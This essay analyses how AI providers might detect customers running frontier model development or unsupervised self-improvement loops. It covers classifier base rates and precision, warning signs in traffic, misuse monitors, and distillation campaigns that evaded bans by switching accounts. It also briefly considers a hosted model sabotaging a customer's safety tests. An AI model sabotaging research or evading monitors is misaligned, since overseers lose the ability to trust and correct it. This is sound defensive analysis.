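It is less clear whether OpenAI or Google does anything similar. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a contractual ban on building competing models is standard in the industry, but a company can have such a ban without using a classifier to enforce it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require safeguards on customers' use of models for self-improvement. In June, Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. That suggests Anthropic's approach was unusual, but the comparison covered all of Fable 5's filters, and most of the strictness was in biology and cybersecurity. Other companies could also have hidden safeguards, which outsiders would have trouble finding.

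### Acceleration or competition

Anthropic describes the safeguard's purpose differently in its system card and its API documentation. In the system card, the danger is that other developers will build powerful AI without adequate safeguards. In the API documentation, "frontier_llm" means that a request could help to develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. A competitor such as the company with the Icelandic chat model can be almost harmless, and a company can accelerate AI development without competing with Anthropic.

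For example, a small firm might write software that makes AI chips run faster and sell it to any laboratory. The firm builds no models, so it does not compete with Anthropic. But it could speed up the whole industry, including the developers with the worst safeguards. The classifier would probably flag the firm's requests, because they concern the kind of code Anthropic gives as an example. Flagging them would serve the purpose stated in the system card, but the label on the refusal would make little sense to the firm.

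By contrast, the well-funded laboratory from the earlier examples would still be a competitor even with excellent safeguards, and it would have no obvious way to argue for looser restrictions. On the help page, Anthropic invites legitimate cybersecurity and biology customers to apply for verification programs that can relax the restrictions, but it mentions no such program for AI development.

Defining the category by competition lets Anthropic rely on a contract the customer has accepted, instead of judging whether another company's safety work is good enough. Such judgments would be difficult, and rivals would have good reason to distrust them. But the definition also makes it easier to suspect that Anthropic is using safety as an excuse to protect its business.

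The definition also affects what a flagged customer learns. If the startup's unsupervised coding agent ever triggered the safeguard, the startup would learn only that its request looked like work on a competing model. It would get no hint that someone should start reading the agent's changes.

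## How rare hazardous use is, and what that does to any test

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of its customers resemble that startup, and Anthropic may not know either. The number matters because a test that works well when one customer in ten is hazardous can be nearly useless when only one in ten thousand is.

### How common the relevant work is

Anthropic regularly publishes the Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) matched conversations to occupations and found that 35% of Claude.ai conversations involved tasks typical of computer and mathematical jobs. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) also sorted conversations by what Claude produced, and only about a sixth of them produced code or other technical work. Part of the gap probably comes from the difference in method, since someone who asks why a program crashes is doing a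 programmer's task but may get an explanation rather than code.

Neither figure separates machine learning from other programming, so a training script counts the same as a shopping website. In the June edition, the kinds of Claude Code request that grow most on weekends include AI agent design, quantitative trading and games, so at least some of the people building agents are probably hobbyists.

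The number of organizations that could train a leading model is easier to estimate. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish safety policies for their most advanced AI, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025. These counts only roughly approximate the number of frontier developers, because a company can sign without training a leading model, and none of the twelve is Chinese. But the true number is more likely in the tens than in the thousands. If all twenty signatories were customers of a provider that served 100,000 organizations, they would be 0.02% of its customers.

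That gives a rough upper limit on the number of careless rivals, but not on the number of hazardous loops. Under the rule proposed earlier, an unsupervised loop can be hazardous with little more than 100 processors, and far more than twenty organizations can rent that many.

### Why 0.03% is not a base rate

In the original system card, which Willison quoted, Anthropic estimated that the first, hidden version of its safeguard on frontier LLM development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. This is the best-known estimate on the subject, but it is probably too low for the visible version, since Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a spokesperson warned of more false positives.

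Anthropic's 0.03% figure is a share of traffic, but people can easily mistake it for a share of developers. Jonathon Ready, the developer whose blog post Willison had passed on, wrote that the safeguard affected 0.03% of developers. A share of all traffic can also understate the effect on machine-learning engineers. In the revised card, Anthropic says the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". If machine learning made up 3% of all traffic and every flag fell within it, 0.03% of all traffic would be 1% of machine-learning traffic, and the share would be higher for engineers who build training pipelines.

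A more serious mistake is to read 0.03% as the share of requests that really are frontier development. As mkotlikov points out, the number tells customers how often the safeguard fires and not how often it is wrong. Flags come from two groups, the restricted requests that the classifier catches and the legitimate ones that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

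The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the classifier flags. Rearranging gives

base rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of restricted requests and wrongly flags 0.01% of legitimate ones. The base rate is then

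(0.03% − 0.01%) ÷ (80% − 0.01%) ≈ 0.025%.

If the false positive rate equals the flagged share of 0.03%, the base rate is zero and every flag is a mistake. Anthropic has not published either error rate for this classifier, and all the combinations below would produce that same flagged share.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.038% | 100% |
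| 80% | 0.01% | 0.025% | 67% |
| 80% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 67% |

In the last row, the classifier misses nine out of ten restricted requests, so the true number of restricted requests is about eight times as high as in the second row, although the flags look the same. Anthropic could estimate precision fairly easily by having experts check a few hundred flagged requests. Sensitivity is much harder to estimate, because the missed requests are scattered through the 99.97% of traffic that the classifier let through.

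Even a correct base rate from this classifier would describe frontier LLM development, not hazardous loops.

The 0.05% figure is older than the 0.03% figure and describes a different classifier, so it is not an update. It comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), an Anthropic paper about a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers ran the filter in the background on real traffic, and it flagged 0.05%. An earlier generation of the filter had refused 0.38%.

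The flagged share fell from 0.38% to 0.05% because the filter changed, so the fall does not show that people lost interest in weapons. For some versions of the classifier, the researchers chose the flagged share in advance by setting the threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A provider that sets its thresholds this way cannot use the flagged share to learn how common misuse is.

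The share also depends on who sends the requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers struggled to evaluate the model because its safeguards kept sending their tasks to a weaker one. The fallback rate varied widely between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench. A company whose daily work resembled that benchmark would almost never get the model it asked for, and an average over all traffic would not show this.

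### A good test on 100,000 organizations

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a provider serves 100,000 organizations, 10 of which run hazardous loops. Its test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

- Of the 10 hazardous organizations, the test flags 9.
- Of the 99,990 legitimate ones, it flags about 1,000.
- Precision is 9 ÷ 1,009, or about 0.9%.

A flagged organization is therefore still more than 99% likely to be legitimate. If the provider cut the false positive rate to 0.01%, the test would flag only about 10 legitimate organizations, and precision would rise to 9 ÷ 19, or about 47%.

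Odds make it easier to see how strong the evidence has to be. Before the test, the odds that an organization is hazardous are 10 to 99,990, or roughly 1 to 10,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate:

90% ÷ 1% = 90.

The odds that a flagged organization is hazardous are therefore about 90 to 10,000. A flagged organization is more likely hazardous than not only if the multiplier is above 10,000, meaning the warning sign is more than 10,000 times as common among hazardous organizations as among legitimate ones. Very few signs are that specific. Catching every hazardous organization would only raise the multiplier from 90 to 100, so nearly all of the improvement has to come from fewer false positives.

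A false positive rate of 1% is realistic for a first check that uses little compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Anthropic uses on Claude Fable 5. After each response, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude names any kind of harm involved, gives a priority score for human review and explains its assessment in one sentence. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more words. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

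Those percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so a harmful conversation that both classifiers miss does not count as an error. They also cover every kind of misuse, and hazardous loops might be harder to recognize than a request for malware because each step of a loop can be ordinary engineering. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector would also wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million legitimate conversations, so it makes sense that Anthropic uses it as one layer among several.

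### Adding a second review

The provider could keep the 1% test and have someone look more closely at each organization it flags. Suppose this second review keeps 90% of the truly hazardous organizations and 5% of the legitimate ones. Of the 9 hazardous organizations that the test flagged, 8.1 remain on average. Of the 1,000 legitimate ones, 50 remain. Precision is now

8.1 ÷ (8.1 + 50) ≈ 14%.

The second review multiplies the odds that a remaining organization is hazardous by another 18, but about six in seven are still legitimate. The provider now misses about two of the ten hazardous organizations instead of one, because each extra review is another chance to dismiss a real case. A third review of the same quality would raise precision to about 74%, but the provider would miss nearly three in ten hazardous organizations.

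Working in stages reduces the time-consuming review from about 100,000 organizations to about 1,000. If each review took two hours, one person could finish in about a year. Anthropic's weapons filter also works in two stages. Anthropic explains that the first classifier can have more false positives because it does not refuse requests itself. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier, and almost none of those customers would have noticed.

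The 14% figure assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that the second review can recognize legitimate organizations that the first test wrongly flagged. The test could flag the safety team because of its pretraining code, and a reviewer who reads the same code could make the same mistake. If the review left half of these legitimate organizations flagged rather than 5%, precision would be only 1.6%. The second review is therefore much more useful if it uses different information, such as the customer's own account of who checks the agent's work.

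All these results depend on the guess that 10 organizations are hazardous. The next table gives the precision if the true number is 1 or 100.

| Hazardous organizations in 100,000 | 1% false positives | 1% false positives, then second review | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 1.6% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 14% | 47% |
| 100 | 8% | 62% | 90% |

With the best test, a flagged organization could be almost certainly hazardous or probably harmless, depending on how many hazardous organizations the provider has among its customers. No provider has published that number. A provider that assumed it was 100 might feel justified in closing flagged accounts. If it were actually 1, about eleven of every twelve accounts closed would belong to legitimate customers.

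### Requests, sessions and organizations

A false positive rate means little until one knows what the provider is counting. Take a classifier that wrongly flags 0.01% of legitimate requests, and a coding agent that makes 500 requests in a session. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag during the session is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

If a classifier wrongly flags one in every 10,000 legitimate requests, an organization that runs 20 sessions of 500 legitimate requests each has about a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A provider that investigated every organization with a single flagged request would therefore investigate most of its busiest customers.

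In practice the errors are not independent. A classifier that misclassifies one request from a chip-design course will probably misclassify the next, but it may never flag a request from a bakery. Anthropic's original estimate suggests that its flags were concentrated among certain customers. If the flagged organizations, fewer than 0.1% of the total, had each sent an average amount of traffic, the flagged traffic, 0.03% of the total, would have been more than 30% of theirs. They were probably heavier users than average, which would make that share smaller. Even so, the flags don't seem to have been random. Something particular to these customers seems to have triggered them, which could have been hazardous research or a harmless specialty.

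The base rate also depends on the unit being counted. In the example, hazardous organizations are 0.01% of all organizations. If each of them ran agents day and night and so sent 100 times the average number of requests, they would account for about 1% of requests. But most of those requests would be routine steps, such as opening a file or rerunning a test, so the share of requests that looked hazardous on their own might be close to zero.

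Mixing units can also make one safeguard look much stricter than another. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The statement, which Interconnects reproduced, concerned the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and distillation. It implies a fallback rate of up to 5% of sessions, which can't be compared directly with 0.03% of traffic. If each affected session had one flagged request out of 500, and other sessions were about as long, at most 0.01% of requests would be flagged.

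Usage studies can also count one job or one person several times. According to the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, Claude Code splits a job into smaller API calls, which the Index labels as separate tasks. Anthropic's later study of Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, so a count of sessions also overstates the number of people.

The organization is usually the best unit for counting hazardous loops, because what makes a loop hazardous, such as who reviews the work and how many processors it uses, depends on the customer's project. But it is an imperfect unit, because a university may have a thousand researchers under one contract and only one running a reckless experiment, and a small firm that wants to avoid attention may spread its work over several accounts.

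### Why nobody has published a count

Anthropic has come closest to letting outsiders count cases of hazardous use. In spring 2026 it allowed three research groups to study Claude usage, which Anthropic believes were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data. The groups used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, in which Claude reads a sample of conversations, answers the researchers' questions about each, and groups similar answers. The researchers see only the groups and their sizes. METR received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations and is still investigating whether they can show how much AI speeds up research.

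This tool suits common behavior better than rare behavior. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the pilot left out all Team, Enterprise and API customers, who probably include most organizations that run research agents at scale. To protect privacy, the tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially. If one conversation in 100,000 belonged to a hazardous loop, METR's sample would contain two or three such conversations, and the tool would probably drop them.

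It can also exaggerate. If researchers ask what is wrong in each conversation and give Claude no way to answer "nothing", Claude will find some fault in every one, however small. The instructions for naming groups also slightly favor descriptions of harm. A careless question about unsafe research loops could therefore flag thousands of student projects.

Reports of actual misuse provide only weak evidence about how rare hazardous loops are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, surveillance and illicit distillation. None of the seven is unsupervised AI research, but Anthropic chose the cases for being notable or new, and a reckless loop might not break any rule that its investigators enforce. Investigators' methods can also miss misuse. Zhang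 and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse since June that other methods had not identified, so a count made in May would have been too low.

The provider may never receive some of the evidence in a form it can count. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that entered public testing in November for customers whose data Anthropic does not retain. The system helps these customers spot misuse spread across many requests, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

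A provider could instead investigate a random sample of customers, but because hazardous use is rare, it would have to investigate many of them to find any. An example from biology shows the difficulty. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for 11 months, and that staff read 62 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. If staff picked those transcripts at random, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only misuse rates above about 5%, so more than six million chats could still have involved misuse. If they picked the most suspicious transcripts, the result is much more reassuring, but only as far as their method of picking can be trusted.

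By the same reasoning, the provider with 100,000 organizations would have to investigate about 26,000 of them and find no hazardous loops before it could be 95% confident that fewer than ten of the 100,000 were running one.

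## What signs a provider can see

A provider that cannot investigate 26,000 organizations has to choose which ones to investigate based on what it can already see. Some of that evidence is in a single request, and more appears over a session or several weeks of an account's traffic. Some, such as who the customer is, comes from outside the traffic.

The table below lists the main signs. "Rival" means speeding up a developer with weak safeguards, "loop" means a customer losing control of its own research, and "sabotage" means the hosted model undermining that research. A weak sign multiplies the odds of the harm by less than 5, a moderate one by 5 to 50, and a strong one by more than 50. These weights are judgments, because providers have not published how often each sign appears among hazardous and legitimate customers.

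| Sign | Harm | Legitimate customers who show it too | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request: a topic such as distributed training | Rival | Universities, safety researchers | Weak |
| Request: code set up for hundreds of processors | Rival, loop | Large firms training specialized models | Moderate |
| Request: a stated plan to let a system build its successor | Loop | Researchers who study such loops | Moderate |
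| Session: repeated cycles of editing, training and scoring | Loop | Anyone using AutoML or a research agent | Weak |
| Session: a score that measures skill at AI research | Rival, loop | People who build benchmarks or test models for safety | Moderate |
| Session: no person intervenes | Loop, sabotage | Anyone who runs agents overnight | Weak |
| Session: the hosted model changes experiments without being asked | Sabotage | Customers whose model made an honest mistake | Weak |
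| Account: high volume | Rival | Any large business | Weak |
| Account: an improved version takes over the next round | Loop | Careful AI developers | Strong |
| Account: logs of training on more than 100 processors | Rival, loop | Universities, large firms | Moderate |
| Outside: a false identity | Rival | People who want privacy | Moderate |
| Outside: a business known to train leading models | Rival, sabotage | Careful laboratories | Strong |
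| Outside: no evidence of who reviews the changes | Loop | Small firms that keep few records | Moderate |

### In a single request

The topic of a request is the easiest sign to check, and Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to trigger on certain topics. But topic alone doesn't distinguish a student from a safety team or a leading laboratory when all three ask how to divide a training run among processors, as they may.

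Code can be better evidence than questions. Few students have 512 processors, so a script configured for 512 should interest a reviewer more than a general question about distributed training. However, people often copy scripts from public projects without changing the settings, and some of those projects come from organizations with huge clusters.

A customer's reassuring statement of purpose should count for little. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Chinese hacking group that presented itself to Google's Gemini model as a security researcher trying out a tool while directing tests against specific American targets. An alarming statement is stronger evidence, since a customer has little reason to invent one. However, people who study self-improvement routinely write such statements in their work.

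Sometimes no single request contains the evidence. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic describes a group of dating apps on which Claude played invented people, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that the operators were deceiving paying users. A hazardous loop could be just as hard to recognize from one request, because a request to fix a bug in a training script looks the same whether or not anyone will check the result.

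### In a session

Over a session, the provider can often see an agent change a script, run it, receive a score and try again. This shows that the customer is automating research, but thousands of harmless customers do that.

The measure the agent is trying to improve matters more. An error score for a sales forecast is reassuring, while a count of the research tasks a new agent completes gives the provider reason to look further, even though safety testers also use such counts. Sometimes the provider cannot tell what the score means, as with LACE, whose designers withheld the measure's name for sound scientific reasons.

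The provider can also look for signs that a person is supervising the agent. People interrupt agents, correct them and ask why they changed something. If an agent runs for three days without any message of this kind, it may be unsupervised, or an expert may be reading every change in a separate program that the provider never sees. The absence of such messages is therefore weaker evidence about supervision than the presence of detailed corrections.

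When most of a loop passes through a provider's model, investigators can see both the cycle and the role people play in it. In one espionage case, Anthropic found a group, apparently linked to the Russian state, whose agents checked whether security software recognized the group's malware and rebuilt the malware when it did. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. The malware made the purpose obvious, but the same cycle applied to a training script would look like ordinary engineering.

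To find sabotage, the provider has to examine its own model's behavior rather than the customer's. According to rud.is' security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic already has Claude Opus 4.6 review internal traffic after the fact, including every output from common agent scaffolds in which a model reasoned at length. A similar monitor could search customers' sessions for unrequested changes to experiments. Most of these would probably be honest mistakes, so one strange edit would be weak evidence of sabotage, but a series of edits that all weaken the same safety test would be alarming.

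### In an account over several weeks

Request volume is a poor guide to hazardous loops. A bank with 50,000 employees may send far more requests than a startup whose agent is rewriting itself. The startup's volume could even fall as the danger grew, because it might move work from the provider's models to a model it had trained.

Watching the same customer over time is more useful. Suppose that in the first week the hosted model writes every change to a startup's agent. By the fourth week, an agent produced in the earlier rounds proposes the changes, and the hosted model only grades them. That shift separates a self-improvement loop from ordinary automated search, and a reviewer could not have found it by looking at either week alone.

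Customers also reveal the scale of their training when they ask for help with it, by pasting in logs that list processors or error messages from the 212th machine in a cluster. Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. Alibaba had used it to research model designs and build training environments, and Zhipu to filter training data and judge model outputs. These findings are good evidence that a provider can recognize serious AI development in its own traffic. But the investigators had linked the accounts to known AI laboratories, and the same requests from an unknown company would have been much harder to interpret.

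### Outside the traffic

A provider can ask customers to prove who they are. When Anthropic detects signs of unauthorized resale, or of use from a country it does not serve, its systems can require an identity check, and it bans accounts that fail. These checks help against rivals that use false names, but they do little about uncontrolled loops, because the founders of a reckless startup can pass them with their real identity documents.

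Checking both a customer's identity and purpose, as Anthropic does for biology customers, is more informative. This would be especially useful for AI development, where a reviewer needs to know what the customer plans to build and who will supervise it.

Knowing a customer's business helps a reviewer with two of the harms, because the reviewer can usually identify a possible rival or a possible victim of sabotage. Few companies train leading models, and most of them publish papers, advertise jobs and announce products. Knowing the business would not help with the hypothetical trading firm whose agent trains its own successor, because that firm would look like any other trading firm.

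A customer's computing resources would be among the most useful things for a provider to know about, but the provider usually has to ask the customer. A cloud company that both resells a model and rents out processors may have records of a customer's use of each, although its contracts and privacy rules may prevent it from combining them.

### A worked example

The number by which a sign multiplies the odds is its likelihood ratio:

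likelihood ratio = share of hazardous customers that show the sign ÷ share of legitimate customers that show it

Suppose the startup with the self-rewriting agent has rented a cluster and begun training its own model. A reviewer sees three signs in its account. The percentages are invented.

| Sign | Hazardous customers | Legitimate customers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An improved version takes over the next round | 60% | 0.5% | 120 |
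| No person intervenes for days | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Logs of training on more than 100 processors | 50% | 2% | 25 |

If 10 of the provider's 100,000 customers run hazardous loops, the odds before any evidence are about 1 to 10,000. Multiplying by all three ratios gives

(1 ÷ 10,000) × 120 × 3 × 25 = 0.9,

or 0.9 to 1, which is a probability of about 47%. On this calculation, the reviewer would think the startup almost as likely to be hazardous as not.

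The calculation is wrong because the signs tend to occur together in legitimate accounts too. The few legitimate customers whose systems take over part of their own development are mostly AI developers, who often leave agents running and rent many processors. Suppose that 75% of these customers leave their agents alone for days and 20% train on more than 100 processors, while the percentages for hazardous customers stay the same. The second and third ratios then fall to 1.2 and 2.5:

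(1 ÷ 10,000) × 120 × 1.2 × 2.5 = 0.036.

The probability is now about 3.5%. That is still hundreds of times higher than for an average customer, so the startup deserves attention even though it is probably innocent.

The reviewer could then ask the startup for records of who checked each change. If 90% of legitimate customers in this position could supply convincing records and only 10% of hazardous ones could, convincing records would lower the probability to 0.4%, and failure to supply them would raise it to 24%. The answer would change the probability more than the second and third signs together, because the traffic doesn't show who checked each change.

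### The tools

Real-time classifiers, which enforce the safeguard on frontier LLM development, are the only tool here that can block an answer. They work best when the request itself contains the evidence.

Later review of stored traffic can find patterns that develop slowly. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that some attacks on its safeguards, and larger campaigns such as espionage, become visible only when a classifier examines many requests together. Since June 9, Anthropic has therefore kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for most customers who previously had an agreement that it would keep nothing. It then deletes the data unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them longer.

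If a provider deletes conversations after thirty days, it may struggle to recognize a loop that develops over several months. The grading scheme proposed earlier counts a customer's computing over three months, so the provider would have to keep some record after deleting the text. A note that an account's logs mentioned 40 processors in March and 300 in May would be enough, and would be much less intrusive than keeping the conversations.

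Privacy-preserving summaries of many conversations, such as those from Anthropic Insights, are bad at finding rare cases. But they could help measure how often legitimate customers show each sign, which is the denominator of that sign's likelihood ratio. If a summary showed that 30% of research-agent sessions run for a day without a human message, the provider would know that such a session is only weak evidence of a hazardous loop.

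Human investigators can combine all this with public information and ask what a project is for, but they are few and their reviews are intrusive. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read retained business conversations, for instance after an automated flag, and logs every access. Investigators could not handle the company's enforcement alone, since Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day.

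### What providers learned from distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is the closest thing to a working precedent. Companies often distill their own models legitimately, but providers object when a competitor secretly distills theirs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt like those it saw, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any business might send this, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the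 same narrow skill.

Different evidence then connected each campaign to a company. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronized patterns. Technical details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

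The campaigns grew during the year. In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a new accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. By September, Anthropic had attributed far more extraction to the company and named seven Chinese laboratories in all, giving totals for five of them.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
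| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Even in the largest campaign, a single account may not have looked unusual. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. One programmer could produce that many in two long sessions with a coding agent. The evidence was in what the accounts had in common, so Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organization and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one at a time.

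Google Threat Intelligence Group found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and Google's systems recognized it in real time. Google has seen such attempts from companies and researchers all over the world. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a US House committee in February that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its restrictions.

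In a joint advisory in September, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. Five of them also appear in Anthropic's September report. Only the advisory lists StepFun, and only Anthropic's report lists Xiaomi and SenseTime. Even organizations with unusual access to evidence can therefore produce different lists, and none of them can count the campaigns that they all failed to detect.

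Anthropic bans accounts, blocks requests when it is confident that they belong to an extraction campaign, and shares technical evidence with other laboratories and the authorities. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the output less useful for training. Google can also degrade the performance of a model trained on extracted outputs. These measures have had mixed results. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and turned instead to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards it thought were weaker.

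### Why a loop is harder to spot

A distiller needs the provider's outputs in bulk because it trains on them, while a self-improvement loop uses them for good decisions and working code and may need very few. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days. Even if each had taken 20 requests, the total would have been 14,000, fewer than Alibaba's accounts sent in ten minutes at their peak.

Distillation is also repetitive, because someone collecting examples of a particular skill asks for it again and again. A research agent, by contrast, may repair a data file, read a paper, rent a processor and rewrite a test in a single afternoon, all of which are normal activities at a software company.

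Many of the distillers were laboratories in China, where Anthropic does not sell access to Claude, so they depended on fraudulent accounts, and investigators could look for the fraud. A startup that runs an unsupervised loop may use its real name, pay its bills and believe that it is doing nothing wrong, in which case the provider has no signs of concealment to look for.

Providers investigating distillation can sometimes confirm their suspicions. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could then follow the process through to the launch. Confirmed cases can be used to build and test a classifier. No provider has published a confirmed case of a customer's hazardous loop, so a classifier for such loops would have to be trained on invented examples or on harmless loops that resemble hazardous ones.

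The last difference is what makes each activity objectionable. A provider can establish unauthorized distillation from the traffic and the contract. But the same research loop may be acceptable if an expert reads every change and hazardous if nobody does, and the expert may review the changes without sending the provider any messages.

### What stays out of sight

Training usually runs on computers outside the provider's control, so the provider may never learn what the customer later did with a model. The customer might have trained it further, connected it to other tools or put it in charge of the next round.

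A customer may also use several providers, or download a publicly available open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Price and reliability are ordinary reasons to do this. Each provider then sees only part of the project, and nobody outside the customer's organization sees the work done by the downloaded model. In one of Zhipu's campaigns, for example, it collected answers mainly from another American company's model and used Claude mostly to grade them, so neither company's traffic contained the whole operation. Providers can share evidence about fraudulent accounts, but they have much weaker grounds for sharing the private research of a customer who has broken no rule.

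Cloud platforms and other intermediaries that resell access to a model may combine many users' requests or remove details that would identify the users. Anthropic found that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, while those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. A reviewer who treated an intermediary's account as one customer might mistake several people's half-finished projects for one alarming project, or miss a real self-improvement loop among thousands of unrelated requests.

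Finally, providers have promised some customers not to keep their data. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes Anthropic's prediction that mandatory retention would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the retention requirement to six models, the Fable and Mythos versions released since June. Other Claude models keep their existing settings. Eligible businesses can also use the Fable models without retention for a limited time in internal applications, though real-time classifiers still check their requests.

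The permanent replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Kovacs described as a way to spot misuse while conversations stay in the customer's cloud. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or the development of cyber or biological weapons. The systems send flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so Anthropic's staff do not have to read anything.

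OpenAI's existing safeguards for customers with zero data retention check each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an addition the company is testing, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but cannot read the conversation. It can use the alert to decide whether to act, and a customer who wants to appeal can choose to share more.

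Who should receive a flag depends on the harm. If a hosted model is sabotaging a laboratory's experiments, the laboratory is the victim and should hear about it at once. If the danger is that a company does not supervise its own research agent, nobody may read a flag sent only to that company. The provider would need at least an alert of the kind OpenAI describes, with a category for unsupervised AI research, before it could question the company.

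## What wrong flags and missed cases cost

If a provider acts on an alert about a company that was supervising its agent properly, the company may lose an hour answering questions, or it may lose access to a model its engineers use every day. If the provider ignores an alert about a hazardous loop, probably nothing will happen in most cases, because most such loops would fail, but occasionally the result could be a disaster. The evidence is lopsided, since many customers have complained publicly about Anthropic's safeguard on frontier LLM development, while nobody has documented a disaster caused by a customer's loop.

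### Doubt under the hidden version

The hidden version lasted only a few days and left no trace that a customer could report, so first-hand accounts from those days describe the fear of being wrongly flagged rather than actual wrong flags.

Jonathon Ready, a developer who blogged about the safeguard on launch day, runs a small self-funded travel app. He had trained its reranker, the model that orders search results, and was fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. He pointed out that CLIP had been frontier research five years earlier. He complained that if Fable 5 gave him bad advice, he could not tell whether the model had made a mistake, his problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction had taken effect. He did not say that Fable 5 had ever weakened an answer to him. The risk of that was probably small, because a reranker is very different from a pretraining pipeline,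 but he had no way to confirm it.

According to *AI Waves 13*, the research platform alphaXiv objected that a researcher whose experiment failed could not know whether to blame the idea, the implementation or the provider. Someone who tested a promising training method with secretly weakened code might abandon the method, and nobody would record the loss.

According to adlrocha's *AI inequality*, Sayash Kapoor, who evaluates how well AI systems do AI research, said that outside testers could no longer distinguish a genuine failure by Fable 5 from an intervention by Anthropic. Their scores for AI research would be too low by an unknown amount. This would have hurt providers too, because they need such scores to judge how much a customer's loop could achieve.

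Safety researchers had trouble telling whether their own work counted. Some train models on filtered text or study what happens inside a model during training, which involves much of the same code as frontier development. As a result, several were very reluctant to use Fable 5.

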